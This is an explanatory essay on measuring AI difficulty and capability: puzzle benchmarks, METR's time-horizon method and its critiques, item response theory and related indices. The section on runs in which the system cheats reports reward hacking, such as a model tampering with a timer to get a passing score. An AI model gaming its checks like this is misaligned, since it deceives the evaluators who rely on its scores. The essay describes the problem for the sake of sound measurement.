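The best-known puzzle in the set is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, but finding it requires hardly any search. To move ten disks, a solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the nine onto it. The same rule works for the nine disks, then for eight, and so on. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) generated all its shortest solutions with a short function based on this rule.

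A solver that knows the rule can still fail because the answer is long. The next table is for a hypothetical model that writes ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and cannot correct mistakes.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
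| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so that chance falls sharply even though no move is harder than the last. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has reached a limit in its reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the related objection that Apple's test confused reasoning ability with limits on output. It also argued that some of the puzzles had no solution and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, but readers can check the arguments independently.

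Output limits can explain failures on the longest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can handle 200,000 tokens at once, so at ten tokens per move it could not write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The solution for ten disks would fit easily, so a failure there needs another explanation, such as accumulated mistakes. Counting impossible puzzles as failures is an error in the test. Solution length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a Tower of Hanoi solution can fill a book and need almost no search, while a 3-SAT solution with ten variables is only ten words long.

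*LEAD* (2026) describes a better way to separate execution from search, which is to put the best strategy in the prompt so that the model only has to carry it out, without external tools. The model also wrote down the position after every move, to distinguish badly chosen moves from mistakes in tracking the pieces. In one version, it saw only the current position and gave a single move. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle whose solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* checkers of each colour. Ten checkers of each colour need 120 moves, compared with 1,023 for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

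Apple's results also describe models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and again reports that models fail as complexity grows. The models it lists, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, date from 2025, so it doesn't test the strongest models of 2026.

The results also depend heavily on whether a model may run code. With code, a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing the rule as a short function and running it to list the moves. On 3-SAT, it can pass the formula to a standard solver, and Hazra and colleagues recommend combining models with solvers for this reason. The test then measures whether the model can translate the puzzle into correct code or solver input.

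### Comparing people with models

People and the early-2025 models both did worst on 3-SAT instances near the threshold. Instances with more solutions were easier for people and for most of the models, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. The two sets of experiments therefore suggest some overlap in what is hard for people and for models, but the overlap may shrink as models learn to search more systematically.

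The experiments described here can't show whether people or language models are better at these puzzles, because none gave both the same instances under comparable budgets. Franco's participants answered "yes" or "no", so they could score 50% by guessing, while the models that scored about 10% had to produce a solution. People worked on puzzles with five variables, had at most 110 seconds and 20 clicks, and saw light bulbs that showed which clauses they had satisfied. The models received their puzzles as text, with up to ten variables.

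*Think Fast* (2026) relates puzzles to human solving time, but it also lacks this direct comparison. It measures what language models can do without writing out their reasoning. One of its tests is the Tower of London, in which the solver rearranges coloured balls on three pegs in the fewest possible moves. The researchers generated 340 puzzles but did not time anyone solving them. They estimated human times of 1.2 to 46.2 seconds with a formula based on earlier psychological research. The formula adds, for example, 2.5 seconds for every counter-intuitive move. If it is wrong for some puzzles, the comparison with human times will be wrong too.

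These puzzles also differ greatly from professional work. The participants in the knapsack, 3-SAT and travelling-salesman experiments came from the general population and had only a short practice session, so they weren't a reference group of experts. A dispatcher's knowledge of which streets flood and which customers are never home before noon wouldn't help her connect 20 random dots on a screen. Franco and colleagues leave open whether their threshold measure works for real-life instances. Their measure for individual instances doesn't depend on random sampling, but it requires the best possible answer, which a computer can calculate for 20 cities but nobody can calculate for a contract negotiation.

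## Timed experts: human working time as the unit of difficulty

Evaluators often measure the difficulty of professional work, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a trading program, by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Researchers have a formula for the difficulty of random 3-SAT puzzles, but none for this kind of work. The best-known scale based on human working time is the *time horizon* from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

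A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. It doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours, as people sometimes assume. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR ignores how long the system takes, so it might finish a two-hour task in five minutes. The horizon also sets a lower standard than Ngo's t-AGI, which has to beat most experts who have time *t*. METR only requires the system's work to pass the same test as people's work.

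### How METR measures human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. These examples show the range:

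| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer) |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, using code for a graphics processor |

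Each task has written instructions, any files the solver needs, and a program that scores the result. Some scores are pass or fail. For the others, METR chooses the score that counts as a success.

METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have the relevant skills but don't know the particular project, like an experienced programmer in her first week at a new company. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. One very slow person affects this mean less than it would affect the ordinary average. If three engineers need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes.

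The AI system receives the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. It consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program that lets the model run commands and receive their output.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success *p* to a task's human time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a system that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If *t* is in minutes, *α* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of *α* and *β* that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different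 sizes.

At the 50% horizon the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The right-hand side must therefore also be 0, which gives

*t*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*)

At 80%, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.386. Solving for *t* again gives

*t*₈₀ = *t*₅₀ / 2^(1.386/*β*)

The ratio between the two horizons thus depends only on *β*. When *β* is small, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizons are far apart.

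On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.42 doublings. Since 3.42 × *β* must equal 1.386, *β* is about 0.405, and *α* is about 3.3. Each doubling of human time then cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance on an eight-hour task and a 25% chance on a 32-hour one. It also gives horizons for stricter success rates:

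| Required success rate | Horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the formula with natural logarithms, which would make *β* about 0.58 for the same curve. METR also reports that until March 2026 its software mistakenly added a penalty to the fit, so it did not find the most likely values as intended. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

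METR calculates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws a random set of task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. The spread of results over many repetitions gives a 95% interval. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, this ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader concluded that there simply wasn't enough data. The reply was that many other curves fit about as well and still show exponential growth. (Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time.)

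### More tasks and a faster trend

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate each system's horizon, so the method doesn't assume this growth.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and new software for running them. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models:

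| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more that people had been timed on | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for models from before 2023) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
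| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from Opus 4.5's revised horizon to 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, takes about five doublings. That would take 32 months if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 21 months if it doubles every 131 days, and less than 15 months if it doubles every 89 days.

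The data don't show which rate to use. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models of the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their predictions differ widely.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the estimates for the strongest systems. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked a valid measured time for 29% of the whole suite and used an expert's estimate instead. The horizons of the strongest systems therefore depend most on the least certain task times.

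By February 2026, even the larger suite was becoming too easy for the models. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a system can do and others that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

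### Runs in which the system cheats

A system can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, a system asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. Some of the tasks that METR revised or removed for Time Horizon 1.1 had made reward hacking too easy.

METR has to decide how to score the runs in which it finds cheating. Counting them as failures may underrate a system that could have done the task honestly, but counting them as successes gives the system credit for work it didn't do. This choice can affect the estimate more than anything else. The time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

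The formula helps explain such a large difference. With a *β* of about 0.4, as for Opus 4.5, multiplying the odds of success by 6.5 is enough to make the horizon about 25 times longer. For a system that passes half of the 11-hour tasks, that means passing 87% of them instead. The higher figure is also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so it depends on extending the curve to task lengths with no data.

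### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks estimated to take humans far longer than earlier ones. METR found that capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can score.

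The update also tests judgment. In one task, AI systems design a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers grade the design. In another, they score philosophical arguments, which people still do better. METR rated the evaluations designed by the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those from models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a design can apparently reach the bar without being something they would use.

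Training may explain part of the gap. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for successful attempts. This is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree about it. Human working time is a poor measure of difficulty on such tasks until someone decides what counts as success. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said researchers need to do much more of this work.

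### How realistic the tasks are

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks are too artificial to show what AI can do in a job. Much of his evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues' own list of differences between their tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task requires the solver to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or require the solver to conserve a scarce resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the solver changes it.

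Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors of this sort. None of the models they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result because those tasks are the most like real work.

Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length. They reply that performance improved similarly on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a reasonable defence of their growth rate, but not of the horizon lengths they report. A model with a two-hour horizon on tidy tasks may have a much shorter one on messy tasks. Even the messier half contained only tasks that a program could score, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower across the full range of software engineers' work. Horizons do seem to be much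 shorter on work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to estimate an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some answers during training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in METR's original suite. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of having been in the training data. But 21 of 35 families is 60%, and the share of tasks may differ because families contain different numbers of tasks.

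METR keeps the content of most tasks private to make such leaks less likely. A model also hasn't necessarily memorised a solution just because it is public. The best check would be to compare models' success on public and private tasks that take humans equally long. If models do much better on the public ones, Witkin's concern is justified.

### Whose time it is

METR found its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. According to Witkin, the HCAST researchers recorded 563 attempts by 140 people, and the original time-horizon study used 286 of the successful ones, or about three per task. He calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social network, to all software engineers.

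He also objects to the pay of $50 to $100 an hour, because people who worked slowly earned more. But people also received bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and people take two hours on average. Everyone who succeeds receives an extra $80, and the fastest person receives another $160. An engineer who wastes an hour earns $80 but may lose the $160 bonus. This gives anyone who might be the fastest a good reason to hurry, though it does little to motivate the others.

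A larger problem is that working time depends on how well the expert knows the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix some issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI systems performed about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. A company would need the five-hour figure to judge whether AI can replace a newly hired contractor, but the shorter one to judge whether it can take over from the person who wrote the code.

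The time horizon is therefore meaningful only relative to its reference group, skilled people who are new to the project. A larger and more representative sample would make the times more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between newcomers and maintainers.

### Failed human attempts

On the longer tasks in the original suite, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR leaves out the failures when it calculates human time, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two engineers finish a task in one hour and two hours, while a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is 1 hour 25 minutes. Counting the third engineer's six hours as a success would raise the mean to 2 hours 17 minutes, and even that is too low because she had not finished.

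ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much this matters. The blog post, dated 29 November 2026, reports four main results:

- Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in human times makes the intervals around the horizons 14% wider.
- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.
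- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The revised estimate for Opus 4.5 is 5 hours 20 minutes, and a factor of 2.3 in either direction gives a range from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes. Such a wide range is of very little use for judging whether the system can do a particular afternoon's work.

The doubling time is much more stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice as long as METR thought, every horizon is twice as long too, and the number of days between doublings stays the same. At 131 days per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons changes the date at which AI reaches a given level by only about five months.

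Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones would not cancel in this way. For example, stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, an important possibility that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Their times would then be shorter than those of typical engineers, so correcting for this would raise the horizons of recent models most and make progress look even faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, but the code is public, so others can look for mistakes.

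### The 50% success rate

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to using a 50% success rate as the standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to alarm that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. He argues that it did so only at that rate, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough to test reliability at 80% or 95%. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about four hours. For Marcus, the main problem with generative AI is that users can't depend on it, which a graph based on 50% success doesn't address. He adds that the tasks cover only software, so the graph doesn't show whether Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

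Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on how much effort it takes to check the work. If a programmer can test a two-hour piece of work in five minutes, a system that gets it right half the time saves her nearly an hour on average, even if she has to redo every failure from scratch. The same rate would be useless for a program that controls an aircraft.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they add less new information than they seem to. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says it added them mainly as a check and they aren't fully independent of the 50% horizons. The whole curve depends on only two parameters, *α* and *β*, so results on long tasks also affect the estimates for short ones.

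Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Its successor does better on long tasks, so its fitted curve is flatter. If the new 50% horizon is 90 minutes and the new *β* is 0.4, the 80% horizon falls to about 8 minutes, even though the successor may be no worse at any short task. METR acknowledges that a more flexible curve would be better, but it wanted a method that was easy to understand.

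The problem gets worse at higher success rates. The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 at 99% comes from the shape of the curve, so it is weak evidence of what the system can do reliably. A system that succeeds 99% of the time fails only once in a hundred runs. To measure that directly, METR would need hundreds of runs on tasks of similar length and almost no faulty tasks, since a single broken scoring program could cause more failures than the system does. Marcus is therefore right that METR's data leave high reliability largely unmeasured, but the data don't show that reliability is as poor as the curve implies.

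Some critics think that measuring AI at a fixed success rate makes it look worse than it should. People also fail more often on long tasks, so a system that completes a very long one half the time might already be better than most experts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing AI's success rates with people's, and claims that METR's trends probably understate progress towards human level. The horizon would then be the task length at which people begin to outperform the system.

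The task length at which human and AI success rates cross fits the claim "as good as an expert" better than a fixed 50% success rate does. But if both rates fall at almost the same speed as tasks get longer, a tiny change in either can move the crossing point enormously. The post agrees that METR needs better human baselines. Those baselines would have to include how often people fail and why, since an engineer who stops because she is bored provides different evidence from one who can't find the answer.

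### The cost of timing long tasks

METR needs longer tasks to estimate longer horizons, and timing people on them is expensive. At $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a 32-hour task costs $1,600 to $3,200 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in the original suite, METR needs about eight attempts to get four successful ones. That comes to $12,800 to $25,600 for one task, or $1.3 million to $2.6 million for a hundred. People would probably fail more often on tasks this long, which would raise the cost further.

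The more than 800 human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Eight attempts at each of a hundred 32-hour tasks would take 25,600 hours, about ten times as long. Each attempt would also occupy an engineer for most of a working week, which is hard to arrange because the people best qualified for such tasks usually have jobs.

Estimating task times is much cheaper than measuring them, but it makes the scale less reliable for long tasks, where AI systems are improving. If experts consistently guess 32 hours for tasks that take 16, every horizon in that range will be twice as long as it should be. Older systems' horizons will be unaffected because they depend on short tasks that people have actually done, so the trend will look steeper than it is. Timing people on a random sample of the long tasks would show whether the experts' guesses tend to be too high or too low, at a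 fraction of the cost of timing them on every task.

### Horizons in other fields

Evaluators can calculate a time horizon for any kind of work if they have tasks, human times and a way to judge success. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses time horizons for cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software with human estimates of how long each would take to fix. Horizons grew exponentially there too, and doubled faster than on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier problems, which would make older models look weaker than they were and exaggerate the improvement since.

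*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, with results for models from June 2023 to February 2026. Language models estimated how long each problem would take a median AI researcher working without AI, and nobody timed people on the problems. METR's engineers had about five years' experience on average and could use the same tools as the AI systems. On RE-Bench, they could also use language models. Such help shortens human times, which lowers an AI system's horizon even when its abilities haven't changed.

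Hours on different scales are therefore not equivalent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields and between groups of people, so a two-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply a two-hour horizon in law or medicine. The WeirdML analysis also has no measured human times to compare its estimates with, as its author admits. If the language models' estimates are wrong about which problems take people longest, the analysis could show steady progress on a scale that has little to do with human work.

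## Difficulty scales inferred from patterns of success and failure

Evaluators can also judge how hard a task is for AI by looking at which systems succeed on it, without timing anyone. A task that only the strongest systems solve is hard for AI, whether it takes a person five minutes or five hours. But evaluators need to know which systems are strongest, and a system that solves 50% of a hard set of tasks may be better than one that solves 60% of an easy set. *Item response theory*, which grew out of educational testing, deals with this by estimating solvers' ability and tasks' difficulty together.

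### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every solver an ability *X* and every task a difficulty *Y*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, writes the formula as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*Y* − *X*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every task. Suppose the parcel firm compares a trainee, an experienced dispatcher and a route-planning program on three kinds of round:

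| Solver | Ordinary weekday (difficulty −1) | Market day (difficulty 1) | December (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee (ability 0) | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| Dispatcher (ability 1) | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| Program (ability 3) | 98% | 88% | 73% |

The firm starts with a record of successes and failures, and a computer searches for the solver abilities and round difficulties that make this record most likely. The solvers don't all have to attempt the same rounds. However, if nobody ever plans a round correctly, the firm can tell only that its difficulty is above a certain level.

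The model assumes that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest is the same for every solver. If the program kept failing on ordinary weekdays and succeeding in December while the dispatchers did the opposite, no choice of numbers would fit both sets of results. Evaluators usually estimate difficulty from the results of AI systems alone, so their estimates may not apply to experts, who may find the same tasks hard in a different order.

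The units are arbitrary too. Only the difference between *X* and *Y* affects the prediction, so the firm could add 100 to every ability and difficulty in the table without changing any percentage. It could also multiply them by ten, as long as it divided the difference by ten in the formula. An ability of 3 therefore means nothing until someone ties the scale to something outside the results, such as human working time.

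### Converting human time into AI difficulty

METR's method assumes that AI difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *θ*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *α* reflects the system's ability, *θ* is the task's AI difficulty, and *β* is the same for every system. To get *θ*, the model uses a curve, *f*, to convert the task's human time into an expected difficulty, then adds one correction for the task's family and another for the task itself. All 26 systems share the same curve, which may rise steeply or hardly at all but can never fall.

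The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks that take a person 25 minutes are on average barely harder for AI than those that take 3 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

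Suppose, for example, that difficulty, measured in log-odds, rises by 0.2 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks and by 2 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes then raises its success rate on 3-minute tasks from 50% to only 55%, while a system whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours raises its success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. But most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to rule out chance. For the strongest systems, the curve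 and the line gave almost the same success rates. The flat stretch therefore changes the estimated horizons of systems from around the time of GPT-4 much more than those of recent systems.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight part of the curve relating difficulty to task length to continue beyond METR's suite, whose tasks take up to about 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises between one week and one month, a small improvement could take a system from week-long tasks to month-long ones. If it rises steeply, the time horizon could seem to stall while systems keep improving.

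METR runs each system several times on each task. In the same data, 83% of these sets of runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A system with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks therefore tends to solve some of them every time and fail others every time. A user who runs it again after a failure has a less than 50% chance of success.

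Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each system's ability without converting them to hours. After they shifted and stretched the scale to fit, these estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, a closer match than their own horizons gave. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of overall ability on METR's tasks even where the hours on the axis are wrong.

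Human time can be a much worse predictor of AI success outside software. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for such work would have very little predictive value, even though it would be precisely defined.

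### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doesn't tie its scale to human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index can therefore combine many *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, whether or not anyone has timed people on them. It treats a whole benchmark as a single item. As Lewis explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

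score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. (This *α* is a different quantity from the one in Nguyen and Fithian's formula.)

The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1. Model A scores 73% on the first, so its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on the second, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 50% on the first and 73% on the second, so it is one unit below A and one unit above B. A is therefore two units above B.

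A real index needs many such links. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. The scale is a convention. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 only because it had changed how it set the scale.

A score of 150 doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with a doctor or a programmer. Epoch could test experts on the same benchmarks, but the comparison would make sense only if the benchmarks' order of difficulty were roughly the same for people and models.

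### Predicting human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to cover many benchmarks and still express difficulty in human time. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of individual tasks from METR's original suite and four other benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems
- MLE-bench, based on machine learning competitions
- GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations
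- Cybench, a set of challenges from cybersecurity contests

Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time for the METR tasks, which have human times. The line explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one should take a person almost two hours. For the other benchmarks, they estimated each task's difficulty from AI results and used the line to predict how long it would take a person.

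On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded human time, but the predictions as a whole explained only 45% of the variation between tasks. Being within a factor of two is easy when tasks take similar amounts of time. If every task took between 20 and 80 minutes, guessing 40 minutes each time would always be within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues also left out the tasks that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable. The method is therefore untested on the tasks that are hardest for AI, where a comparison with experts would be most interesting.

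The Cybench times are first-solve times, which show how long the first team in a contest took to solve each challenge, whereas METR's times are averages for skilled people who are new to a project. A method that correctly predicted METR-style times should probably overestimate first-solve times, so the close match on Cybench is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

A larger test used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which people had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The median prediction rose from each band to the next, and the predictions fitted the bands better than estimates from two language models that had read the problem descriptions.

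Liu and colleagues assumed a straight line throughout, which conflicts with Nguyen and Fithian's curve. If AI difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a difficulty at that level could correspond to almost any time in that range. The predictions for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, in the middle of that range. These times also seem short for GDPval, since experienced professionals designed its tasks to reflect real work. A language model graded the GDPval answers without seeing any expert's work, and a lenient grader would make the tasks look easier than they are.

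Liu and colleagues also found that horizons double about every six months, and they present this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because although the newest models had no METR results in the dataset and their abilities were estimated from other benchmarks, the conversion into minutes relies on METR's tasks. Any error in METR's human times would carry over into the new horizons. Even the ranking of models depends on the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in Epoch's index.

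### Asking a language model how long a task takes

A cheaper method is to ask a language model to estimate from a request how long the work would take a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how people use OpenAI's Codex, a tool that does programming and other computer work. It reported that the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

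To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues gave the model 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people to solve each problem, and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. The model can distinguish easy problems from hard ones reasonably well. But a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation in those times, and a model whose estimates were all three times too long could get the same correlation. The model did tend to give longer times than the fastest solvers needed. Johnston and colleagues attribute this partly to the five fastest solvers being much quicker than a typical experienced worker.

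Codeforces problems are also self-contained, whereas a request such as "fix the login page" could take ten minutes or two days, depending on code the model may not have seen. The check therefore gives less support to the eight-hour figure than to the claim that users are sending harder requests.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, lets researchers compare human and AI difficulty without fitting a curve. Its 108 tasks require an *agent*, an AI system that acts on its own, to operate a computer. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim using emailed receipts, charges from a bank and a PDF tutorial. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

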